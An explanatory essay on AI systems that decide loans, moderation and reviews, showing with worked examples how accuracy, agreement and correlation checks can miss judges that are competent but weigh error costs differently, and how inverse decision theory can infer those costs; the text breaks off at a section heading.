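# AI judges that are competent but hold different values, and how audits can detect the difference

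## AI judges and the quality checks they pass

An AI judge is an AI system that decides cases, or scores them for a decision, in place of a person or alongside one. Lenders use AI judges to grant or refuse loans, employers to shortlist applicants, online platforms to take down posts, and scientific conferences to review papers. Before adopting an AI judge, an organisation usually compares its decisions with what later happened or with what experienced people decided. These quality checks can catch a system that assesses its cases badly. It is much less clear that they catch one that assesses them well but weighs competing goals differently.

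In a hypothetical case, a self-employed carpenter asks a bank for $18,000 to buy a van. She has paid her rent on time for eleven years, and her income grew by a fifth last year. But her income varies from month to month, and she missed three credit card payments two years ago after an injury. The loan officer estimates a 12% or so chance of default and approves the loan. The AI judge arrives at the same estimate but refuses the loan, because it refuses everyone above 10%. The bank's policy is to support sound small businesses and keep losses low, with no rule for weighing one goal against the other. Both decisions are therefore defensible, and neither rests on a factual mistake. Whether she repays won't settle which decision was right, since both were based on an estimate that she probably would.

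An auditor compares the AI judge's tradeoffs with those of a reference, which can be people, a written policy or law. In this comparison, the reference is the loan officer.

### Who has the last word

An AI judge can decide alone, recommend a decision to a person, or add an opinion beside human ones.

Consumer lending has gone furthest in letting AI systems decide alone. Upstart, a US company whose software assesses borrowers for lenders, reports that more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart. Meta similarly automates the removal of millions of posts from Facebook and Instagram.

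The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that settles disputes outside the courts, has an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes argued on documents only. The system drafts a recommended award, and a human arbitrator reviews the analysis, revises it if needed and issues the binding decision (AAA-ICDR, 2025; the ICDR is the association's international division). Before the arbitrator takes over, the parties check the system's understanding of their submissions, as AAA-ICDR explained when it launched the service. That check covers facts, so the arbitrator has to notice if the draft weighs a late delivery too heavily against a defective wall.

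An AI judge's opinion is not binding when it only supplements human judgement. For example, the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence placed AI-written reviews beside the human reviews of its submissions. Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research, quoted in an article from the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab, similarly recommends that people use AI judges to improve their own judgement, not to replace it.

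In practice, there is little difference between recommending and deciding. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. When a woman who had been refused a loan asked for her data, SCHUFA replied that its partners made the actual decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). According to the German court that referred the case, banks refuse the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. The CJEU held that a score on which a lender "draws strongly" is itself an automated decision. An auditor can apply the same reasoning to an AI judge. If a reviewer signs nearly every recommendation, the AI judge's tradeoffs carry over almost unchanged, even if the reviewer is formally the one who decides.

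### Scores and instructions

Most AI judges belong to one of two families: statistical scores trained on past outcomes, and language models that follow a written instruction.

Developers build a statistical score by collecting past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that were or weren't repaid, and fitting a formula that turns the features of a case into a probability. SCHUFA's method, as the CJEU describes it, assumes that a person will behave like others with comparable characteristics. The formula only predicts risk, so someone at the lender still has to choose the cutoff above which to refuse a loan, and that choice determines much of the tradeoff. The choice of what to predict also affects it, because a lender that predicts missed payments will refuse different people from a lender that predicts its own profit. Outsiders often can't inspect any of this. SCHUFA cited trade secrecy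 when it declined to tell OQ which elements went into her score and how much each one counted.

A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply. It can judge a loan application without any training on loans if the user writes an instruction and supplies the file. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination in such systems, turns a model into an underwriter by telling it to "Decide whether to APPROVE this loan application" and to assign an interest-rate tier from 1 to 5. One variant also asks it to reason first about "the relevant qualifications, risks, and fit". Neither instruction gives a cutoff or suggests how many good borrowers a lender should turn away to avoid one default. The model still decides, so it applies some tradeoff between the two. That tradeoff comes from its training and the wording of the prompt, and a bank could use the model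 without anyone there having chosen it.

A longer instruction helps only as far as its author can spell out the criteria, which people find hard. Zahra Ashktorab of IBM Research told the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab that users' criteria depend on context and keep changing as users see more of a model's outputs.

Some systems combine the two families. AAA-ICDR trained its AI arbitrator on past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples, so it probably learned some of the earlier arbitrators' tradeoffs along with their reading of the facts.

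### Checks against outcomes

Suppose a lender of small, short-term, high-interest loans once granted all 200 applications in a batch, so it knows how each one turned out. Lenders seldom do this because it costs money, but otherwise they never learn what a refused applicant would have done. A loan officer and an AI judge then review the 200 files without seeing the outcomes. The numbers in this example are invented.

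| Loan officer | AI judge | Repaid | Defaulted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approves | approves | 138 | 10 | 148 |
| approves | refuses | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| refuses | approves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| refuses | refuses | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| **All** | | **160** | **40** | **200** |

*Accuracy* is the share of all decisions that are correct. The officer approved 150 people who repaid and refused 18 who defaulted, while the AI judge approved 138 who repaid and refused 30 who defaulted. Each made 168 correct decisions out of 200, an accuracy of 84%. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally. A high score can also be misleading, since approving everybody in this batch would be 80% accurate. In its online machine learning course, Google advises against optimising for accuracy when one kind of mistake is more serious than the other, which it says is the case in most real applications.

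Both judges are looking for defaults, so a *false positive* is a refusal of someone who would have repaid, and a *false negative* is an approval of someone who defaults. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of people who repaid, which is 10 of 160 for the officer (6%) and 22 of 160 for the AI judge (14%). This rate is low when a judge refuses few good borrowers, and refusing nobody brings it to zero. The false negative rate is the number of false negatives divided by the number of people who defaulted, which is 22 of 40 for the officer (55%) and 10 of 40 for the AI judge (25%). This rate is low when a judge catches most bad loans, and refusing everybody brings it to zero.

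These rates depend on where a judge sets the cutoff. An *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots the true positive rate, here the share of defaulters the system would refuse, against the false positive rate at every possible cutoff. A strict cutoff gives a point toward the upper right, and a lenient one gives a point toward the lower left. The *area under the curve*, or AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. As Google's *Classification* explains, it equals the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen positive case (here, a defaulter) a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

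AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with a model that estimates the risk of ovarian cancer. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged, but a surgeon who followed the new figures would advise even the highest-risk patient against advanced surgery. Van Calster and colleagues object to people concluding from good statistical performance that a model is fit to guide decisions. They don't fault AUC itself, which was designed to measure ranking.

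A person who only says yes or no yields a single point on such a graph. The officer's point is at 6% and 45%, the AI judge's is at 14% and 75%, and both could lie on the same curve. In *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024) warn researchers who compare people with machines that people who process information equally well can land on different points because they use different cutoffs. Among the Chinese doctors in their data, some diagnosed almost every patient as high-risk and others almost none, though differences in skill also played a part.

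### Checks against people

In many cases, no later event can prove a decision right or wrong, such as whether a post was hateful or a paper deserved publication. Evaluators instead use agreement scores, which measure how often or how closely the AI judge's decisions match those of the reference. The simplest is *percent agreement*. The officer and the AI judge made the same decision on 148 + 28 = 176 of the 200 files, or 88%. This score counts every matching decision, whatever the reason for it, and when most files are easy, they account for most of the score.

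Two judges who both approve most applications will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for that:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, here 0.88. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each judge kept the same approval rate but chose which files to approve at random. Kappa measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this chance level. The officer approves 86% of files and the AI judge 74%, so by chance they would both approve 0.86 × 0.74 = 0.636 of them and both refuse 0.14 × 0.26 = 0.036, which gives Pₑ ≈ 0.673 and κ ≈ 0.63. On Landis and Koch's widely used 1977 scale, anything between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial" agreement, though they based these bands on opinion, not evidence.

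Kappa barely depends on the direction of disagreement. In the table, the AI judge is stricter in all 24 disagreements. If each judge had instead been stricter in 12 of the 24, as one would expect from two people with the same standards and some noise, agreement would still be 88% and kappa would be 0.625. Kappa is therefore almost the same for a consistent difference in strictness as for random scatter, and slightly higher for the consistent difference.

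Where judges give scores instead of verdicts, evaluators often report the *correlation* with human scores, usually Pearson's r:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

Here x and y are the two judges' scores for the same case, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Correlation is high when the AI judge's scores rise and fall with the human's. Say the officer rates the risk of five applicants at 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, and the AI judge rates each two points higher. The correlation is a perfect 1, but if the bank refuses everyone at 6 or above, the officer's scores lead to two refusals and the AI judge's to three. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) point out that a language model grading answers can likewise correlate perfectly with people while being too harsh or too lenient throughout, so they added a test based on kappa. Of the 54 models they examined, 36 passed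 the correlation test and 27 passed both. The models had to compare an answer with a known correct one, which leaves little room for tradeoffs, so a pass is mostly evidence that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

Language models also do well on such checks in more specialised work. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, reports a median agreement with experts of 0.83 across 13 studies and a median kappa of 0.78 across 10 studies.

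Organisations also collect *user ratings*, in which the people who receive or use the decisions say how clear, helpful or fair they found them. Raters reward what they can see and appreciate, such as a thorough and courteous explanation. An applicant who sees only her own letter can't rate a tradeoff, because a tradeoff is a pattern across her letter and the other 199.

### What the checks leave open

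If the invented lender replaced the officer with the AI judge, accuracy would stay the same, and a quality report could also cite 88% agreement and a substantial kappa. But 24 people who would have got a loan would no longer get one, and 12 of them would have repaid. The false positive and false negative rates reveal this shift if they are reported separately, but they don't explain it. The AI judge may treat a default as a worse mistake than the officer does, or it may have overestimated the risk of those 24 applicants. If these are faults, they need different fixes. Two judges could also match on every error rate and still refuse different people, because one gives more weight to irregular income and the other to old missed payments. It remains to be established which differences in tradeoffs can go undetected by all of these checks, and what other evidence would reveal them.

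## Competence, values and what an accuracy score can show

To judge the carpenter's application, the loan officer had to estimate how likely the carpenter was to default and then decide whether that risk was too high. Making a good estimate takes competence, while the cutoff for acceptable risk depends on the officer's values. The officer couldn't determine that cutoff from more evidence about the carpenter.

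The estimate and the cutoff can change separately. In Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, court judges who set bail saw an algorithm's prediction of the risk that a defendant would miss court or face a new arrest. Albright studied a change to the algorithm's recommendations that left its predictions the same, and found that the recommendations had their own effect on the court judges' decisions. The Minneapolis Fed's article on the research, *Who decides*, describes recommendations as a "normative mapping from prediction to action".

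### The refusal rule

Let *p* be the probability that an applicant will default, *a* the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid, and *b* the cost of a missed default, meaning a loan to someone who doesn't repay. Refusing is a mistake only if the applicant would have repaid, so its expected cost is (1 − p)a. Approving is a mistake only if the applicant defaults, so its expected cost is pb. A judge that wants the lower expected cost refuses when

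pb > (1 − p)a

or, after rearranging, when

p > a / (a + b)

The cutoff depends only on the cost ratio b/a, so doubling both costs doesn't change it. This ratio is the number of good payers the judge would turn away to avoid one default. The AI judge that refuses everyone above 10% acts as if a default were nine times as bad as a wrong refusal. The officer approved the carpenter at 12%, which implies a ratio of at most about 7.3. The judge and the officer could therefore disagree about her even if their ratios were fairly close.

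*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto et al., 2021), a paper from Facebook, derives the same rule with a medical example. If an untreated cancer is four times as bad as needless chemotherapy, a doctor should treat every patient whose risk exceeds 20%. This threshold doesn't depend on how common the cancer is. Similarly, a lender that moves into a town with more defaults will refuse more people without any change in its values, so a difference in refusal rates is not by itself evidence of different values.

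Correct decisions can have costs and benefits too. Elkan (2001) showed in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that the costs of all four combinations of decision and outcome still reduce to one cutoff. In that general version, *a* is how much worse it is to refuse a good payer than to approve them, and *b* is how much worse it is to approve a defaulter than to refuse them.

The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists such costs for a widely used set of German loan records. Classing a bad customer as good costs 5 and the reverse costs 1, which puts the cutoff at 1/6, or about 17%. Elkan objects that these costs are incoherent. A refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant was, yet the table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. The objection matters for calculating a bank's profits, but it doesn't change the cutoff. If both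 refusals cost 0 and a good loan earns 1, the difference between lending and refusing is still 1 for a good customer and 5 for a bad one.

The loan file doesn't determine how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Bakalar and colleagues point out that this weighting doesn't have to follow any objective ranking of harms, and that it often favors some people's interests over others'. A spam filter hurts publishers when it removes legitimate posts and readers when it lets spam through. If a platform treats a wrong removal as ten times worse than missed spam, it should remove only posts that are at least 91% likely to be spam.

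An organisation can also adopt a ratio by accident. Standard learning methods aim for accuracy, which in a yes-or-no problem means a cutoff of 50%, as Elkan notes. A bank that used such a method without discussing costs would adopt a ratio of 1 and lend to someone with a 49% chance of default.

A single ratio is a simplification. *Example Dependent Cost Sensitive Logistic Regression for Credit Scoring* points out that loans differ in size, term and interest rate, so the costs of both errors differ between customers. A judge that is stricter about large loans than small ones may be applying the lender's values correctly.

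### Two judges at 85%

Suppose two judges each review the same 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 would default.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters approved | 100 | 50 |
| Good payers refused | 50 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Total cost if a missed default costs 5 and a wrong refusal 1 | 550 | 350 |
| Total cost if a missed default costs 1 and a wrong refusal 5 | 350 | 550 |

Judge A's total in the first cost row is 100 × 5 + 50 × 1 = 550, and the other totals are calculated the same way. In general, A costs 50(b − a) more than B. B is therefore the better judge for a lender that minds defaults more than wrong refusals, and A is better for a lender with the opposite priority. They tie only if the two errors are equally bad, which is the assumption behind comparing them by accuracy.

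If A and B estimate risk identically but B has a lower cutoff, B refuses everyone A refuses and another 100 people. Of those 100, 50 are defaulters and 50 are good payers, so refusing them all produces as many errors as approving them all. The same thing happened in the batch of 200 files, where the loan officer and the AI judge disagreed about 12 defaulters and 12 good payers. Accuracy can't show a disagreement over people who are as likely to default as to repay, even though a lender with a cost ratio of 5 would consider it plainly wrong to approve them.

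Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal competence either. Signal detection theory, a psychological model of such decisions, treats a judge as combining the evidence in a case into one number and acting when that number passes a threshold. The gap between the numbers for defaulters and good payers depends on how well the judge perceives the difference between them, while the judge chooses where to set the threshold. If the numbers for both groups follow bell curves of the same width, A's error rates correspond to an AUC of 0.86 and B's to 0.90. B would then be stricter and also somewhat better at telling defaulters from good payers. With other curve shapes, A and B could have the same AUC, and we can't tell which is true from the 85% figures.

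### Other reasons why judges differ

Value divergence is the disagreement that would remain between two judges if they saw and predicted the same things. An auditor has to rule out other causes before attributing a disagreement to values.

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Factual error | Compare each judge's estimates with outcomes, or give both judges the same estimate |
| Random noise | Put the same case to the same judge again |
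| Artefact | Change something irrelevant, such as the order of the options |
| Value divergence | See whether a consistent gap remains after the other tests |

A judge's factual error can look like leniency. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of 758,027 defendants in New York City to train an algorithm that predicts who will miss court. Court judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. The judges may have valued liberty highly or failed to recognise the risk.

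Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient court judges with stricter ones who heard similar cases. If both groups rank defendants correctly by risk, the stricter judges should jail the riskiest of the people whom the lenient judges release. The second most lenient fifth of court judges could have made all their additional detentions, compared with the most lenient fifth, from the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only 33.2% came from that group, so misjudged risk explains a large part of whom they chose to jail. Noise also contributed. A model that imitated the court judges' usual decisions did much better than the judges themselves, which suggests that whatever swayed them in individual cases mostly made their decisions worse.

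A weakness of such a test is that the algorithm may be predicting something other than what the court judges care about. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found that the algorithm could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities. Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York City's court judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

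Asking a judge the same question twice can rule out random variation in its verdicts, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) examined 2,160 attempts by AI agents at customer-service tasks. An AI judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked again, yet it passed 929 of the 1,007 attempts that the test's own scoring had failed. This disagreement is stable, but it looks more like a lack of competence than a different set of values. Other researchers found that AI judges were poor at identifying failures on the same test, with an AUC of 0.65 at most.

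The evidence for a difference in standards is better in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), where people and three AI judges assessed legal reasoning about human rights cases. The AI judges matched the human labels 96–98% of the time on whether a step of reasoning was present, but they differed much more over how good the reasoning was. Claude Opus 4.7 gave lower scores than the people did, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most lenient judge of conciseness. The three AI judges also agreed with each other more than the people did, so an auditor who compared them only with one another would have underestimated how much they differed from people.

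Artefacts are easier to test for. An auditor can show a judge each pair of options in both orders and check whether its verdict stays the same. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of a mixed group of AI judges, only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same on average. The judges chose whichever option came first in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%. Some models favour the second option instead. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed when the order was swapped. It chose the second text both times in 794 of them and the first text both times in one. An auditor who always listed the stricter option second would have mistaken this habit for strictness.

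Newer models show less position bias, and it has almost disappeared from the 2026 language models in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). But models still vary a lot. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the share of wins for one position departs from one half, and found a departure of 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model. The test takes little enough effort to run every time.

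All five of the 2026 language models in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* still favoured longer answers, which is harder to classify as an artefact or a value. Longer answers often contain more, so favouring them may reflect a preference for thoroughness, which is a value. Reference datasets also differ on length. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), longer answers tended to win in one and lose in another. A judge's sensitivity to a feature is an artefact only if the people whose judgements form the reference would consider that feature irrelevant, so the auditor has to ask them.

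### The argument from conflict cases

Suppose a foundation tests an AI judge on 1,000 pairs of grant proposals, asking it to choose the better proposal in each pair based only on originality and feasibility. In 900 pairs, one proposal is better on both. The other 100 are conflict cases, in which one proposal is more original and the other more feasible. The foundation's human panel always puts originality first, and the AI judge always puts feasibility first.

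The two judges agree on all 900 clear pairs and disagree on all 100 conflict cases, which is the most that two competent judges who care about both criteria could disagree on this set. Their agreement is still 90%. If each chooses the first-listed proposal half the time, Cohen's kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80, the top of the "substantial" band.

Real AI judges differ in their priorities. *JudgeProfile* fitted weights to models' judgments and found that one version of Google's Gemma puts following instructions above correctness, while another puts empathy above correctness.

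The general argument runs as follows.

1. A competent judge can tell which option is better on each criterion.
2. If one option is better on every criterion, any judge that gives each criterion some positive weight will choose it, however the weight is divided.
3. Agreement on such pairs is therefore evidence of competence and carries no information about how the judges divide the weight.
4. In a conflict case the choice depends on the weights, so competent judges with different weights may choose differently.
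5. An agreement score averages over clear cases and conflict cases in whatever proportion the test contains them.

It follows that a high agreement score can't rule out value divergence unless the test contains enough conflict cases. If *q* is the share of conflict cases and *d* is the share of those on which two competent judges differ, then

agreement = 1 − qd

Judges could agree on 98% of a test's cases if they differ on one in ten conflict cases and those make up 20% of the test, or if they differ on every conflict case and those make up only 2%.

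The second premise is the most open to challenge, because a judge might count a criterion such as length negatively and would then disagree with the panel on some clear pairs too. But those disagreements would lower its agreement score and make it easier to catch. The argument requires only that some judges with different values fit the premise, and the feasibility-first judge does.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves a related result for yes-or-no decisions. If the correct decision is always certain, no method can reliably infer how bad the decision-maker considers a false positive relative to a false negative, however many decisions it observes. For example, nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, so that decision can't distinguish people who care most about public health from people who care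 most about freedom. A decision about a traveller with symptoms and no test result could distinguish them, because it's uncertain whether the traveller is infected.

Clear cases also affect error rates. Bakalar and colleagues observe that most posts on a social network are as harmless as "Happy birthday!". Each of these posts lowers the false positive rate without testing anyone's judgement.

A low kappa despite high raw agreement can be a sign that a test is too easy. In *EJAI* (2026), two people and an AI judge checked whether another AI system's claims were faithful to their sources. Raw agreement was 89.5%, but kappa was only 0.25, and only 0.34 between the two people. *VIAS* (2026) compared two AI judges on 41,376 items and found 87.6% agreement with a kappa of 0.544. These low kappas show that the raw percentages overstate the agreement, but an auditor still has to sort the disagreements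 by type to tell conflict cases from slips.

### Labels that already contain values

A defender of accuracy scores can reply that good labels already contain the institution's values. If the foundation's own panel labelled the test pairs, its preference for originality is in those labels, and only a judge that shares it can score 100%. Sometimes accuracy is a good indicator of shared values. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) studied European Court of Human Rights decisions and found that models whose criterion weights more closely resembled the court's were also more accurate (r = 0.85).

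The defender is right about the labels, but they reveal a judge's values only in proportion to the conflict cases tested. In the foundation's test, 900 of the 1,000 labels would be the same whether the panel preferred originality or feasibility. A competent judge with the opposite priority to the panel's scores 90%, and one that flips a coin in every conflict case scores about 95%. However a competent judge weighs the two criteria, its score falls between 90% and 100%.

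Smaller differences are easy to miss. An AI judge that disagrees with the panel on a fifth of conflict cases scores 98%. In a random sample of 200 pairs, the margin of error is about two points either way, and a few careless labels could explain the whole shortfall. If all 200 pairs were conflict cases, the same judge would score 80%.

Labels can also contain the labellers' mistakes. Bakalar and colleagues warn that a system trained on biased labels will learn the bias, so even a judge that scores 100% may have copied errors that the institution never endorsed.

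### Severity, and passing as one more person

Correlation does not detect a uniform shift in severity, such as the two extra points in the earlier example. The formula uses only each score's distance from that judge's own average, and adding the same amount to every score leaves those distances unchanged.

Such shifts occur in practice, though they are rarely so neat. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) compared five language models with 26 payment-industry experts as judges of merchant risk assessments. The models gave scores that were 0.46 points higher on average than the experts' scores, although GPT-5.1 was almost exactly in line with the experts. With a fixed pass mark, a shift like that lets more assessments pass. It could come from lower standards or from a failure to notice flaws, and a correlation with the experts' scores would not reveal either problem.

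Two judges can also reach similar scores for different reasons. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), people and an AI judge rated the behaviour of AI models, and their scores correlated at 0.84. Both also marked the criteria behind each score. On a measure of overlap from 0 to 1, their choices of criteria reached 0.69 for good behaviour but only 0.11 for bad behaviour. The correlation between scores did not reveal this low overlap. Vague criteria or the rating interface may explain part of it, so it is weak evidence of different values.

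Because people don't always agree, many evaluators ask only whether an AI judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. A judge with quite different values can meet this standard when people disagree a lot, as reviewers of scientific papers do.

Suppose a lender has several loan officers and 1,000 applications, of which 800 are clear and 200 are borderline. The officers agree on the clear ones, and each approves half of the borderline ones, independently of the others. Any two officers therefore agree on 800 + 100 = 900 applications. An AI judge that decides the clear applications as they do but refuses every borderline one also agrees with each officer on 900. Its agreement rate is the same as another officer's, but if it replaced the officers, borderline approvals would fall from about 100 to none. The officers' differences partly cancel out across many cases, but the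 AI judge always errs towards refusal.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) uses agreement among annotators to judge whether a model's way of combining evidence falls within the human range. It notes that even experienced people weigh the same evidence quite differently, and the wider that range is, the more easily a model falls inside it. In *TO-Agents* (2026), the AI judge's kappa with human raters of engineering designs was only 0.138, but the paper suggests that it could serve as an "additional fifth rater". On another set of designs, kappa was around zero or below.

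An overall match can hide a gap on one criterion. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026), an AI judge agreed with people 65.3% of the time, exactly as often as people agreed with each other. On the criterion that concerned personas, the AI judge agreed with people 47.0% of the time, while people agreed with each other 57.7% of the time.

### Thirty everyday tasks

A test made up largely of conflict cases gives very different results. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues gave 30 tasks to 100 US crowdworkers and six language models, and ran each model 100 times per task. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All are now old, and their main answers date from August and September 2024.

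On 21 of the 30 tasks, all six models differed significantly from the people. One task was to buy a fruit basket, for $50 at a farmers' market or $45 at a chain store. The people chose the market 76% of the time and Claude always did, but the other five models each did so at most 5% of the time. When a greener flight cost more, 28% of people chose it. Llama 3.1 and Claude chose it in about half of their runs, and Llama 2 and Gemini never did. Asked to divide ten students into two study groups, the people and GPT-4o mostly mixed abilities, while the other five models mostly separated strong students from weak ones.

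These three tasks are good evidence of different values, because the prompts included the prices, emissions or test scores and the arithmetic was easy. Some of the other gaps are weaker evidence. The models chose older songs for a playlist than the people did, which could just reflect their training data. GPT-3.5 added an average tip of 9.0% to a restaurant bill, compared with 19.1% for the people, which may have been due to errors about US tipping customs or in arithmetic.

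A significant difference in this study also doesn't always mean that a model disagreed with most people. Every model always chose a $15 battery from a shop that doesn't sell customers' data over a $12.50 one from a shop that does, and 70% of the people made the same choice. The models differed only in being unanimous. But on the fruit basket, five models almost always chose what most people rejected.

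The choices were hypothetical, so people may have picked the more ethical option because they gave up nothing by doing so. Arunasalam and colleagues acknowledge this effect, which could have widened the gap on the fruit basket.

The newer models were no closer to people than the older ones. GPT-3.5 was statistically indistinguishable from the crowd on four tasks and GPT-4o on two, while Llama 2 was indistinguishable on four and Llama 3.1 on one. This fits the view that competence and values are separate, though newer models would also be easier to tell apart from a varied crowd if their answers were more uniform.

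Arunasalam and colleagues also tested whether the order of the options caused the gap between the models' choices and the people's. When they reordered the options in two tasks, all six models changed their choices substantially, but no ordering made those choices resemble the people's. The order therefore affected the size of the gap but did not create it. Order also could not explain the differences on the 19 tasks that had no ordered options.

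## Inferring how a judge prices each kind of error

A loan officer's decisions imply how many good borrowers the officer treats as worth turning away to avoid one default, even if the officer has never thought about it. An auditor who knows the risk in each file can work out that number. *Inverse decision theory* is a method for doing this. It infers how bad each kind of error would have to be for a judge's decisions to make sense. Earlier researchers had proposed it for doctors who choose treatments from a few test results. Laidlaw and Russell then worked out when it succeeds and how many decisions it needs.

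### From decisions to a cutoff

The auditor begins with a decision problem, which consists of a population of cases and a number *c* between 0 and 1. The population specifies what the judge sees in each file and how often files like it turn out badly. Laidlaw and Russell scale the two costs to add up to 1, with *c* as the cost of a false positive and 1 − *c* as the cost of a false negative. The refusal cutoff is then *c*, so the lender refuses everyone whose risk of default is at least *c*, and the cost ratio is (1 − *c*)/*c*. The auditor knows the population and sees the decisions, but has to infer *c*.

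Each decision sets either a lower or an upper limit on *c*. A judge that approves an applicant with a 9% risk must have a cutoff above 9%, and one that refuses an applicant with a 12% risk must have a cutoff of 12% or less. Suppose the loan officer and the AI judge each decide five files.

| Risk of default | Loan officer | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | approves | approves |
| 9% | approves | approves |
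| 12% | approves | refuses |
| 18% | refuses | refuses |
| 45% | refuses | refuses |
| **Range for the cutoff** | 12% to 18% | 9% to 12% |
| **Range for the cost ratio** | 4.6 to 7.3 | 7.3 to 10.1 |

Removing the 3% and 45% files would change neither range. The 12% file, which could be the carpenter's, is the only one that separates the two judges.

An auditor who can write test files can choose the next one from the middle of the range, so that either decision halves the range. Three more files would narrow the AI judge's range from three percentage points to less than half a point, as long as the judge applies its cutoff consistently.

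### How many decisions it takes

With past decisions, the auditor has to take the cases as they come. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the estimate of *c* will be within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of decisions *m* satisfies

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

Here *p_c* is the density of cases near the cutoff, so p_c ε is the share of cases that fall within ε above it, and the same share falls within ε below it. The auditor needs at least one case in each of these two bands. The probability that all *m* cases miss a given band is at most e^(−m p_c ε), and the formula keeps the chance of missing one or both bands below δ.

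Suppose the auditor wants to estimate the cutoff to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. Then 185 decisions are enough if 2% of all cases fall in each band, but it takes 1,845 if only 0.2% do. Laidlaw and Russell also prove a lower limit on the number of decisions any method needs, and it differs from this one only by a constant factor, so no other method can do much better. A large archive of easy decisions can therefore be less useful than a few hundred borderline ones. When every outcome is certain, the bands are empty, which is why the auditor can't learn from such decisions how the judge weighs each kind of error.

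The auditor can also run the calculation separately for different groups. Laidlaw and Russell suggest asking whether an emergency doctor weighs errors the same way for patients with and without insurance. If the doctor treats insured patients for a suspected heart attack when the risk is 10%, but uninsured patients only when it is 20%, the doctor is more willing to miss a heart attack in someone without insurance.

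### Judges that ignore part of the file

So far we have assumed that the judge makes the best possible use of the evidence. Suppose instead that a loan officer with a 12% cutoff never reads rent records. An applicant has an 8% risk on the full file but looks like a 15% risk without the rent history, so the officer refuses the loan. An auditor who used the 8% figure would conclude that the officer's cost ratio is at least 11.5, when it is about 7.3.

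If the auditor knows which parts of the file the officer uses, the auditor can recalculate every risk from those parts alone. Laidlaw and Russell show that the same formula then holds. If the auditor doesn't know, they have to infer both what the officer reads and how the officer weighs each kind of error, which takes far more decisions. In Laidlaw and Russell's bound, halving the margin of error then roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed, instead of doubling it. In some problems of this kind, the relative weight of the two errors remains ambiguous however many decisions the auditor sees.

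Laidlaw and Russell show that if an auditor assumes only that a judge is close to optimal, many values of *c* can fit the same decisions, even with unlimited data. To infer *c*, the auditor also needs some idea of how the judge falls short, such as which information it overlooks.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

The method also depends on knowing the risk in each case, and auditors usually estimate risk from past outcomes. But the decisions under study determine which outcomes are on record, a problem called *selective labels*. A lender, for example, sees repayment only for the loans it granted.

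The invented batch of 200 files avoided the problem because the lender granted every loan. If the AI judge had made the decisions, it would have refused 52 people, including 24 whom the officer would have approved. The lender would never learn that 12 of those 24 would have repaid. It could tell from its records only that the officer's more lenient policy would have added 24 loans, and that anywhere from none to all of them would have defaulted.

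If the officer had been in charge, the outcomes of those 24 loans would be on record, and an auditor could count the AI judge's errors on them. The outcomes for the 28 people whom both judges refuse would still be missing, but those cases can't affect a comparison between the two judges. Selective labels therefore prevent the comparison where a new judge is more lenient than the old one.

Estimating refused applicants' missing outcomes from approved borrowers with similar files is risky. The officer may have refused some applicants for reasons not recorded in the file, such as an evasive answer in an interview, and those applicants would be worse risks than the approved borrowers with similar files.

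### A pretrial risk score in Wisconsin

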